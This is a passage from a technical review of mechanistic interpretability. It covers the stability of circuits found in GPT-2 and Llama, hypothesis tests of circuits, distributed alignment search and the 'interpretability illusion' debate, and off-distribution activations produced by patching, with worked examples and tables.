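Two circuits of 10 edges that share 8 have 12 distinct edges between them, so their Jaccard index (J) is 8/12, or 0.67, although each includes 80 per cent of the other. Differences in size also lower the index, so a circuit of 10 edges that lies entirely inside one of 28 scores only 0.36. Chance overlap is close to zero, because GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges in this analysis and two random sets of 100 would share 0.3 of an edge on average. A Jaccard index of 0.3 is therefore far above chance, even though most of the edges appear in only one of the two circuits.

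### Resampled data and changed settings

Méloux and colleagues searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, one further trained to follow instructions. For the bootstrap test, they drew 100 new samples from each dataset with replacement, so each sample repeated some inputs and left out others. They also generated new datasets and paraphrased the prompts. The table gives the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits.

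| Model and task | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, subject–verb agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | Not tested |
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama, indirect object | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama, greater than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Instruction-tuned Llama, greater than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Average of all combinations tested | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

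Surprisingly, resampling one dataset changed the circuits more than generating new datasets did. This may be partly because a bootstrap sample contains fewer distinct inputs, but the circuits also differed in how well they reproduced the model. On the indirect object task, Llama's bootstrap circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66 per cent of inputs, compared with 15 per cent for the circuits from new datasets. Low overlap between circuits that fail to reproduce the model is weak evidence about the model's mechanism. The greater-than circuits in Llama are better evidence of instability, because they matched the model on about four fifths of inputs and still overlapped by only 0.42.

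Changing the search settings can alter the circuit more than changing the data does. For the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama, one group of settings gave a circuit of 28 edges and another gave a circuit of 10. The two circuits shared only three of their 35 distinct edges, a Jaccard index of 0.086. They were almost equally accurate, disagreeing with the full model on 19 and 20 per cent of inputs.

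These searches differed in their replacement value and in whether they combined an edge's scores by sum or by median. Changing only the replacement value gave 16 edges, all among the original 28, so most of the disagreement appeared when the search also switched to the median. The median ignores edges that matter greatly on only a minority of inputs, which the sum would count.

However, the searches did not pick edges at random. Across 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, found under many settings, only 464 edges appeared, and the most common was in 92 per cent of the circuits. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their index could hide a stable core because it weights all edges equally. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average bootstrap overlap exceeds 0.8. Of the eight model-task combinations in their bootstrap test, only the agreement task in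 GPT-2 small meets this standard.

### A steadier estimator and mixed templates

Some of the instability comes from how the search estimates effects. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, improved on EAP-IG, a version of EAP that moves the input from corrupted to clean in small steps. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation by its average gradient over the steps. Their method, CEAP, instead multiplies the gradient at each step by the activation's change in that step, then adds up the results.

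Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first step and from 0.9 to 1 in the second, and the output's gradient is 2 in the first step and 0 in the second. The activation contributes 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 to the output, which is the value CEAP gives. EAP-IG weights both steps equally, so it multiplies the average gradient of 1 by the total change of 1 and gives 1. Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP always ranks the branches by how much patching each one changes the output, while EAP-IG may not. Across four models and three tasks, the circuits CEAP found on different samples overlapped at least as much as those EAP-IG found, and often more.

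Circuits still differed between sentence templates when Wu and colleagues used a better estimator. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Circuits also depended on the template in the indirect object and greater-than tasks, and in a second model. They argue that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because a task can be phrased in countless ways.

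This experiment measures something different from the one in which Méloux and colleagues report an overlap of 0.80 for paraphrases, so both results can hold even though they seem to conflict. If half the prompts in a dataset rely on edge A and half on edge B, a circuit averaged over the dataset will contain both edges every time. It will look stable even though no prompt uses all of it. Finding a circuit for each prompt separately shows that the prompts rely on different edges.

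*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) supports this account using a different search method. The circuits found for individual indirect object prompts cluster by wording and name order, but many of the signals passed between components recur across templates.

Wu and colleagues also explain why faithfulness scores can be extreme on single sentences, such as the scores above 10,000 per cent that Miller and colleagues found. The score divides the circuit's response to the change of input by the full model's response. If the model's response is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the score is 2,100 per cent, although the two responses differ by only 0.2. The extreme scores came mostly from sentences on which the model barely responded, so they are poor evidence that the circuit is wrong.

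### When different edges mean a different mechanism

A circuit found on one kind of input can be run on another, which is a more direct test than comparing edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* applies this test to a copying task in five Pythia models. The prompt contains five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again. The model has to produce the target. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands in the training data, plus a mixed control, and ran each search on three datasets, which gave 75 circuits.

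In the largest model, pairs of circuits from the same frequency band had an average Jaccard index of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for pairs from different bands, so most of the disagreement would have appeared without any change of band. The disagreement also had little effect on performance, since circuits in all five models kept 99 to 102 per cent of their accuracy when run on another dataset from their own band.

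The researchers then took the edges common to all five conditions and added those found in only one band. The added edges were hardly specialised, since they raised accuracy on the other bands by 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own band. In the four larger models, edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the accuracy lost when using the common edges alone.

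A method that could not detect different mechanisms would give the same result, so the researchers built a positive control. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Direct ablations confirmed that six of these models used different groups of components for the two rules, and the circuit comparison detected the difference in both edges and performance.

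Circuits did not always transfer fully between bands. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words scored 92 per cent on more common words, but circuits found on more common words scored only 72 per cent on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this difference to the circuits from rarer words being larger. A circuit can therefore fail on new inputs because the search pruned too much, even if the full model processes both kinds of input the same way.

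Different edges suggest different mechanisms if the difference exceeds the variation between repeated searches and the edges found in only one condition help mainly in that condition. The circuits for different word frequencies fail the second requirement. Wu and colleagues' template groups easily meet the first, but there is little evidence that they meet the second. In one case, Wu and colleagues tried to make the model favour plural verbs by patching a circuit found on another sentence, and the model favoured singular verbs instead. This failure shows that circuits don't transfer reliably, but it doesn't show that every template has its own mechanism.

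### The indirect object circuit on altered prompts

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tests the indirect object circuit on prompts that its proposed algorithm, which discards the repeated name, cannot solve. The researchers inserted "Mary was happy" before the final clause, so that both names appeared twice, and then added another sentence about Mary, so that her name appeared three times. The table gives logit differences.

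| Occurrences of the right name | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit as a share of model | Circuit from a new search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 | |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 | 1.621 |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 | 0.974 |

Repeating the correct name made the full model do worse, as it had in Wang and colleagues' own test. The isolated circuit performed better than the full model, although it should have failed completely.

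Nainani and colleagues traced the isolated circuit's success to the faithfulness test. In the original circuit, only the second "John" has connections leading through the duplicate token heads to the output. The test ablates the corresponding paths from every other word, so the isolated circuit cannot detect that "Mary" repeats and always suppresses "John". In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the isolated circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John". The original prompts repeat only one name, so the faithfulness score of 0.895 did not reveal this difference.

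The researchers then repeated the original path patching on the new prompts. They found the same 26 heads, with 10 extra edges when "Mary" occurred twice and 20 when it occurred three times. The new circuits kept all 110 of the original edges, so their Jaccard indices with the original were 0.92 and 0.85. The new circuits reproduced a little under 80 per cent of the model's logit difference.

The list of heads therefore also applied to prompts outside the template on which Wang and colleagues found it, but the connections were incomplete and the algorithm lacked a rule for choosing between two repeated names. Head 2.2 may provide part of that rule. It attends mainly to whichever name came first, and the model does better when that name is the right answer. The altered prompts still end with the same clause, so they extend the claim about the heads only slightly.

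### From one task to another

Studies that compare circuits for different tasks have mostly counted shared heads. According to the review in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Merullo and colleagues (2024) found that the circuits for identifying indirect objects and for naming the colour of an object share about 78 per cent of their heads in GPT-2 Medium. Dutta and colleagues (2024) divided step-by-step reasoning in Llama 2 7B into decision-making, copying and inductive reasoning subtasks. Heads identified for inductive reasoning alone preserved over 90 per cent of accuracy on all three.

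Two circuits that share heads can be less alike than they look, because the same head may receive and send different information in each. Preserving every outgoing connection of a selected component can also hide how much a circuit is missing. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised the copying-task accuracy of the edges common to all conditions by 85 percentage points.

Low overlap can also mislead, by making circuits seem more different than they are. Hanna and colleagues' grammatical circuits overlapped little but could often perform each other's tasks. Similar outputs don't guarantee a common mechanism either. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), also cited in the review, found that models can produce similar-looking repetition through different internal computations.

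### Statistical tests and random controls

A circuit may be unstable and still much better than chance. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, devised three strict tests of what an ideal circuit should do:

- *Equivalence.* The circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other on about half of the inputs.
- *Independence.* With the circuit removed, the remaining network's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
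- *Minimality.* Removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added to the circuit.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two programs compiled into transformers | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence, small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation, small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
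| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater than, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test measures how often the circuit scores higher than the model, not by how much. A circuit that always scores 0.01 below the model therefore fails, while one that scores far too high on half the inputs and far too low on the rest passes. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the data did not reveal a violation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss one.

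The minimality test removes one edge at a time, so it can mark a backup connection as unnecessary. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the edges in the indirect object circuit and about half of those in the greater-than circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

Two more lenient tests compare a circuit with random ones from the same network. In the first, the indirect object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's edges. This test is fairly easy to pass, because a random circuit of that size will usually lack some important edge. In the second, removing any of the four circuits found in trained models did more damage than removing an equally large random set of edges from outside the circuit. When the random sets could include the circuit's own edges, removing the Python circuit no longer did clearly more damage.

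A different control checks whether the search would find an equally good explanation in a network that had learned nothing. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, take their title from a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social perception in a dead fish. They propose giving the same architecture random weights, running the same analysis on B such networks and calculating

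p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

Méloux and colleagues demonstrated the test on probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from a network's activations. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than guessing at every layer of BERT, an older language model, but they did not do significantly better than probes on randomised copies of BERT at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only at the middle layers. The same formula would work for circuits, with faithfulness as the score, but the paper includes no such experiment. Méloux and colleagues call the control a very low bar. It can show that a result depends on what the network learned, but not that the proposed circuit is the only one consistent with the evidence.

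### Several circuits that pass the same tests

In small networks, researchers can check directly whether an explanation is unique. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are only true or false. They kept the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They tried two strategies: finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and proposing an algorithm and then looking for its variables in the activations.

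Neither strategy gave a unique answer. Several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also matched the network under interventions, and one algorithm could match different parts of the activation space. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with network size.

Different algorithms can compute whether exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. One checks that at least one input is true, but not both. Another checks separately for "A without B" and "B without A", and returns true if either holds. A network that runs both algorithms in parallel contains a complete circuit for each, which is a form of the redundancy discussed earlier. A search for the smallest faithful circuit could return either one, and small changes in the data could determine which.

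*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* points out that unstable searches are consistent with this kind of ambiguity but do not prove it, because noise also makes circuits differ. More inputs and a better estimator reduce the noise, but they cannot distinguish between explanations that fit every result of the chosen test equally well. Distinguishing between those explanations requires an intervention for which they predict different outputs. For the "or" network and the backup network described earlier, one such intervention was to remove A while holding B at its intact value.

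## Interventions on directions learned by optimisation

A network can spread one variable of a proposed algorithm over many neurons, and the same neurons can carry several variables. Replacing the activations of a whole component, such as an attention head, then changes other variables too, while replacing one neuron's activation changes only part of each variable it carries. Researchers therefore also patch directions in activation space, which are weighted combinations of a component's neurons.

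Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example. A network decides whether two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are both true (1 for true, 0 for false). Its two hidden neurons hold mixtures of the inputs:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Suppose x₁ is false and x₂ is true, and a researcher wants to change only the network's representation of x₁ to true. Copying h₁ from a run in which both inputs are true gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output stays "false". But rotating the two hidden values by 20 degrees recovers x₁ and x₂ as separate coordinates, and copying the first coordinate from the same run changes the output to "true". A researcher who patched only neurons would wrongly conclude that the network does not represent the two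 inputs separately.

### Distributed alignment search

In a large network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns it in three steps:

1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and rotate the activations at a chosen place with an orthogonal matrix, which changes the axes but preserves lengths and angles.
2. Replace one or more of the base's rotated coordinates with the source's, rotate back, and finish the base run.
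3. Compare the output with the answer the proposed algorithm would give if the corresponding variable took its source value, and adjust the matrix by gradient descent to bring the two closer.

The network's own weights stay fixed. The researcher chooses how many coordinates to replace, although a later version of the method, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns this number too. The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

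Geiger and colleagues tested a small network that had learned to output "true" when two pairs of objects were both equal (A, A, B, B) or both unequal (A, B, C, D). DAS found directions for "the first pair is equal" and "the second pair is equal" with 100 per cent accuracy, whereas the best groups of neurons reached 73 per cent. A high score can still mislead researchers about what a direction represents. In a language model that judged whether one sentence implies another, a set of directions seemed to encode the relation between two words, such as "taxi" and "car". A second search split these directions almost perfectly into one part for each word, so the network had stored the words rather than the relation.

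They also ran DAS on untrained networks, which performed at chance. DAS could not raise the accuracy in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. An optimiser can therefore find directions that steer an untrained network if there is enough random structure to search.

### A direction made from two unrelated parts

To patch a single direction, let v be a vector of length 1, and let h(A) and h(B) be the component's activations on inputs A and B. Patching from A into B along v gives

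h(patched) = h(B) + [v · h(A) − v · h(B)] v

The patched activation has A's value along v and B's value in every direction orthogonal to v. The patch can change the output only if the activations for A and B differ along v and later layers respond to changes along v.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that v can get these two properties from two unrelated directions. One is *causally disconnected*, meaning that its value differs between the inputs but nothing later responds to it. The other is *dormant*, meaning that it has the same value on both inputs but later layers would respond if it changed.

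Suppose an activation has two coordinates and the output equals the second. The first coordinate is disconnected and the second is dormant. Let h(A) = (2, 0) and h(B) = (−2, 0). The output is 0 on both inputs.

| What is patched from A into B | Resulting activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate (disconnected) | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate (dormant) | (−2, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 2) | 2 |
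| Other diagonal (0.71, −0.71) | (0, −2) | −2 |
| Whole activation | (2, 0) | 0 |

Along the first diagonal, the projections of the two activations are 1.41 and −1.41. The patch therefore adds 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71) = (2, 2), so the difference in the disconnected coordinate also changes the dormant second coordinate, giving it a value of 2 that neither input produces. If v makes an angle α with the first axis, the output changes by 4 cos α sin α. This is largest at 45 degrees, where v mixes the two parts equally, so optimising only for the change in output favours this direction.

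### A misleading direction and a faithful one in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues looked for such a direction in the indirect object task. They patched between sentences that differ only in whether "Mary" or "John" comes first, to try to make the model output the subject. The S-inhibition heads carry this position signal to the name movers through the residual stream. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for it. Its 3,072 neurons feed into only 768 output values, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space are disconnected.

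The researchers trained one direction in this MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token, and tested them on new names and a new template. In the table, 100 per cent means that the patch makes the right and wrong names equally likely, and a higher figure means that it makes the wrong name more likely. The "connected part" of a direction is what remains after removing the part that has no effect on the MLP's output or, for the stream, no direct effect on the name movers.

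| What is patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching one direction in the MLP removes almost half of the logit difference, even though patching the entire MLP slightly strengthens the right answer. Most of this effect disappears when the direction's disconnected part is removed. The effect of the direction in the residual stream barely depends on its disconnected part. This direction also resembles one that Makelov and colleagues obtained without DAS, by calculating which change to the stream would most shift the name movers' attention between the two names. The cosine similarity was 0.78, against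 about 0.03 for random directions.

The table does not rule out another interpretation, which Makelov and colleagues discuss. The MLP might contain two subspaces that both carry the position signal and normally cancel each other, like the two diagonals in the example above. Patching one of them would then reveal a real mechanism that patching the whole layer hides. They think this is less likely, because features that are individually strong but cancel almost exactly should be rare. They also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, added the resulting change to the real layer's output, and found a direction with an even larger effect. The direction's existence therefore seems to depend on where the layer sits in the network more than on what it has learned. By their argument, every MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream should contain such a direction,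 and it would be surprising if all those layers took part in the task. (The same construction can also work as a permanent edit to the weights.)

They recommend patching the residual stream, where no earlier component can send information past the patch at that position, and checking a direction's role with evidence other than its effect on the output. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows the first recommendation and chooses subspaces for their statistical independence from each other, without using their patching effects.

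### The reply

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), written by several of the researchers behind DAS, first argues that the test for an illusion also rejects good directions. Its example is Makelov and colleagues' own toy network, which turns an input x into the hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which equals x. The third neuron carries the signal. Its direction is (0, 0, 1), and removing the disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the full direction gives 5, as it should, but using the shortened vector gives only 1.8.

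This calculation depends on leaving the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) shorter than the length of 1 that the patch formula requires. Rescaling it to length 1 brings the output back to 5. Wu and colleagues mistakenly state in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger. But rescaling does not improve the test in this network. Because the output is a single number, every direction that affects it has the same connected part once rescaled, so the misleading direction also passes. The test is more informative in the MLP, whose output has 768 dimensions.

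Their second argument is geometric. Inputs make activations vary in many directions, and there is no reason for this variation to avoid the directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction will usually have a disconnected part. Wu and colleagues agree that cases like the MLP direction will be common, but they regard them as facts about representations and reject the word "illusion". They add that the toy network can be seen as computing x − x + x, which copies the input in two ways, and that linear algebra gives no reason to prefer either description. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the toy network's hidden layer makes the misleading direction look like the faithful one. But they argue that a similar rotation in a transformer would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream, and that researchers have good evidence that different kinds of component do different things.

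The remaining arguments concern the experiments:

- *Few answers changed.* The MLP direction flipped 4.2 per cent of answers in a model that solves the task about 91 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues count this as a failure to find any structure.
- *The logit measure can exaggerate.* If a patch lowers an answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves although the behaviour is the same. This example starts from a near tie, however, while the model's average logit difference was about 3.3. Makelov and colleagues argue that several heads share the position signal, so shifting almost half of the difference is a lot for one component.
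- *Activations are correlational evidence.* Makelov and colleagues also showed that the disconnected part separates the two name orders better than the connected part does. Wu and colleagues answer that such patterns do not establish causes. The patching results in the table do not depend on them.
- *The factual recall experiment overfitted.* Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL, but they trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction need only encode "give the other answer". This objection is strong, but it does not apply to the indirect object experiment, which used held-out sentences.

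Wu and colleagues repeated the indirect object experiment and obtained nearly the same accuracies, 70 per cent in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the MLP. Both groups therefore agree that the stream carries the position signal at this point and that the MLP contributes little. They disagree about how to interpret a direction that has an effect its whole component lacks. Makelov and colleagues argue that the patch has created a variable that the network does not use, while Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as "evidence of latent causal structure". Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). The conference version keeps the word "illusion" and adds that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset.

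### Why a part can exceed the whole

Other results show a milder form of the same puzzle. Intervening on the whole activation has an effect, but intervening on a learned direction within it has a larger one. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, ask whether the extra effect comes from the network or from how researchers train the direction.

Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let w be the gradient of the logit difference, which gives the output's sensitivity to each coordinate. To first order, meaning that the response is treated as a straight line over the range of the patch,

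effect of the whole activation = w · Δ

effect along a unit direction d = (w · d)(d · Δ)

For any complete set of orthogonal directions, the effects of the individual directions add up to the effect of the whole activation. So if one direction has a larger effect than the whole activation, the others must together have a negative effect.

Suppose Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Patching the whole activation changes the output by 1. Patching along the direction halfway between w and Δ changes it by 1.207, and patching along the direction at right angles to that one changes it by −0.207. The variable changes only the first coordinate, and patching that coordinate alone changes the output by exactly 1. The halfway direction gains its extra 0.207 by also moving the second coordinate, so its larger effect does not mean that it isolates the variable better. In Makelov and colleagues' case, w is (0,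 1) instead, so patching the whole activation has no effect, while patching along the halfway direction changes the output by ½.

For a single pair of inputs, the largest effect that any direction can have is

½ (w · Δ + ‖w‖ ‖Δ‖)

This maximum exceeds the effect of the whole activation unless w and Δ point the same way. Training will move towards it if the objective always rewards a larger effect. DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, which rewards a higher probability for the source's answer until the model is nearly certain of it. Makelov and colleagues trained their directions to maximise a logit difference, which has no such limit.

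### Results in fourteen models

Tanyel and Ayvaz first tested this at the last position after the final layer. Everything that affects the answer passes through this activation, so replacing all of it has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. They trained single directions on 90 tasks in models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Directions trained with cross-entropy had a larger effect than the whole activation in 1,103 of 1,168 task-model combinations. The median effect was 1.6 to 3.0 times that of the whole activation, depending on the model. They then trained from the same initial directions with a squared error that penalised any departure from the whole activation's effect. The effects of these directions differed from that of the whole activation by a median of 3 per cent.

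The geometry also predicted the size of the excess. On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle between the change in activation and the direction that affects the answer was 79.7 degrees. At that angle, the formula gives a maximum of about 3.3 times the whole effect. Excluding one model that caps its logits, the angle measured before training predicted the largest effect a search could find, with a median error of 2 to 6 per cent in each model.

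A learned direction could have a larger effect than the whole activation because the activation also carries a second feature that opposes the first, which a good direction should leave out. Some of the tasks changed a noun as well as its number, for example from "senators" to "minister". Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt these so that only the number changed, and the learned direction still had a larger effect in all 84 cases. The excess also appeared in all 13 models tested on indirect object sentences with held-out templates, so overfitting does not explain it either.

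In six smaller models, they compared the two kinds of patch at 18,221 combinations of a layer and a part of the sentence. Patching the learned direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300, patching the learned direction changed the answer even though replacing the whole activation had no significant positive effect, including when the activation at one other part of the sentence was also replaced. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4 per cent of the effect of changing the input.

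Attention explains much of the excess inside the network. In one film review, "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", replacing the whole activation at the verb in layer 10 of a small Qwen model gave 9 per cent of the effect of changing the input, while intervening on the learned direction gave 86 per cent. This intervention made the last word attend more to the verb, and its effect fell to the same 9 per cent when Tanyel and Ayvaz held the attention weights fixed. Across all locations, fixing attention removed 58 per cent of the summed excess but only 10 per cent of the effect of replacing whole activations.

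### CausalGym and a proposed check

These results change how to read published rankings. CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark, compares seven ways of finding directions on 29 grammatical tasks, and DAS typically scores two to three times as high as replacing the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code swaps two token positions, which affects 19 of the tasks. On the other ten, DAS beat whole-activation replacement in all 90 combinations of task and model size, while the other methods did so in 76 of 600. When Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the comparison in six models, DAS's advantage over whole-activation replacement at the places DAS had selected accounted for essentially the whole gap, so DAS had found directions with larger effects but not better places to intervene. One path traced through a model in the CausalGym paper still held up.

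They were more cautious about another published result, in which intervening on a sentiment direction in Pythia-1.4B had 109.8 per cent of the effect of intervening on the whole activation. When they repeated the experiment, they got 114.7 per cent, with an interval from 85 to 137, so the direction's effect may not be larger than that of the whole activation.

They propose a check for any learned direction:

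1. Measure the effect of replacing the whole activation at the same place, either alone or together with one other part of the sentence, whichever gives the larger effect.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of this, and do not count any excess as stronger evidence about the place.
3. If the whole activation has no positive effect but the direction does, do not conclude that the network uses the place.

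They also advise repeating the patch with attention held fixed. The check needs at most five patched runs per pair of inputs and works for directions found by any method.

Replacing the whole activation is also an imperfect standard. It measures a net effect, so it cannot show whether two real mechanisms cancel within a component. It can also miss a location whose information the network duplicates elsewhere. Including one other part of the sentence in the replacement helps when there are two copies of the information, but not when there are three or more. Most of the internal measurements come from models with at most a billion parameters, where the first-order theory is also less accurate.

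### What this adds to the dispute

By this check, the MLP direction in GPT-2 small is not evidence that the network uses the layer, because the direction's effect was 46.7 per cent and the whole layer's was −8 per cent. This supports Makelov and colleagues on the practical question of where to locate the position signal. It does not settle whether the direction reveals a latent structure, which Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open as a matter of interpretation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) discusses the related problem of interventions that activate hidden pathways.

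The new results also weaken two parts of the reply. Better held-out data would not remove every inflated effect, since the excess persisted on new templates. Accuracy, the measure Wu and colleagues prefer, can fail to show any excess. If replacing the whole activation already gives the right answer every time, intervening on a direction with three times that effect gives the same accuracy.

However, effect size does not separate the faithful direction from the misleading one. Makelov and colleagues' direction in the residual stream also had a larger effect than the whole activation (140.7 against 123.6 per cent), and they had good reasons to consider it faithful. In their toy network, the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as the whole activation, so it would pass the check. The better evidence for the residual stream direction is that the S-inhibition heads write to it and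 that it closely matches the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive.

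## Internal states the network never produces on its own

The misleading direction that Makelov and colleagues found works by changing a dormant coordinate, which has the same value on every ordinary input. The patched activation is therefore off-distribution. An intervention can also produce an off-distribution activation from values that are each ordinary. The values in an activation tend to vary together, so changing only some of them can create a combination that doesn't occur on ordinary inputs.

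### Swapping one coordinate on a disc

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this for a simple case in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a network's natural activations for some class of inputs fill a disc with centre c and radius r. One activation lies at the right-hand edge, at c + (r, 0), and another at the top, at c + (0, r). Patching the first coordinate of one into the other gives c + (r, r). Its distance from the centre is

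√(r² + r²) = r√2

or about 1.41r, so the patched activation lies outside the disc even though each of its coordinates has a natural value.

The result extends to almost any shape in any number of dimensions. If swapping coordinates between points in a set never produces a point outside it, the set must contain every combination of the permitted coordinate values, because swapping one coordinate at a time can build any of them. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes contains every combination. Patching along learned directions is the same operation on rotated axes, so it has the same problem.

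The proof shows that some swaps land outside the set, but not that most do. For two points picked at random from a disc, only about 9 per cent of swaps land outside. Replacing the whole activation avoids the problem where the replacement is made, since the new value comes from a real run. But that value may still be inconsistent with activations elsewhere in the network.

Grant and colleagues then measured how far three common methods make activations diverge from natural ones in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations of two classes. Sparse autoencoders replace an activation with a reconstruction built from learned features. The third method was a version of distributed alignment search (DAS). They measured divergence by the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the points in one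 set must move to match another set. For all three methods, the distance between altered and natural activations was larger than the distance between matched sets of natural activations. They do not conclude that the methods give wrong answers.

Interventions don't always shift activations by a large amount. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that steering, patching and adding noise in Gemma 3 changed the length of the activations by at most 10 per cent, about as much as they vary naturally. The same interventions at a control position moved the activations about as far but had a very different effect on the model's stated confidence. General disruption therefore doesn't explain the result, but a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, and that starts only at the original position, still could.

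### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call a divergence *harmless* if later computation ignores it. If the next step multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and v is a change for which Wv = 0, then

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

and the step gives the same result with or without v. A divergence can also be harmless when a later step uses only part of a value. Suppose the output depends only on the sign of a variable b, and b is normally large when another variable a is large. Patching in a small positive b next to a large a creates a pair of values that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same.

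A divergence is *pernicious* if it activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that stays inactive on natural inputs but affects the output under the intervention. Their example is a small network with four inputs and three hidden units, each of which outputs zero if its sum is negative:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

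The network assigns an input to class A if the three units add up to more than zero, and otherwise to class B. Each class has two natural states. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and mean-difference patching adds this vector to a class B state to turn it into a class A state.

| State | h | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
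| A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

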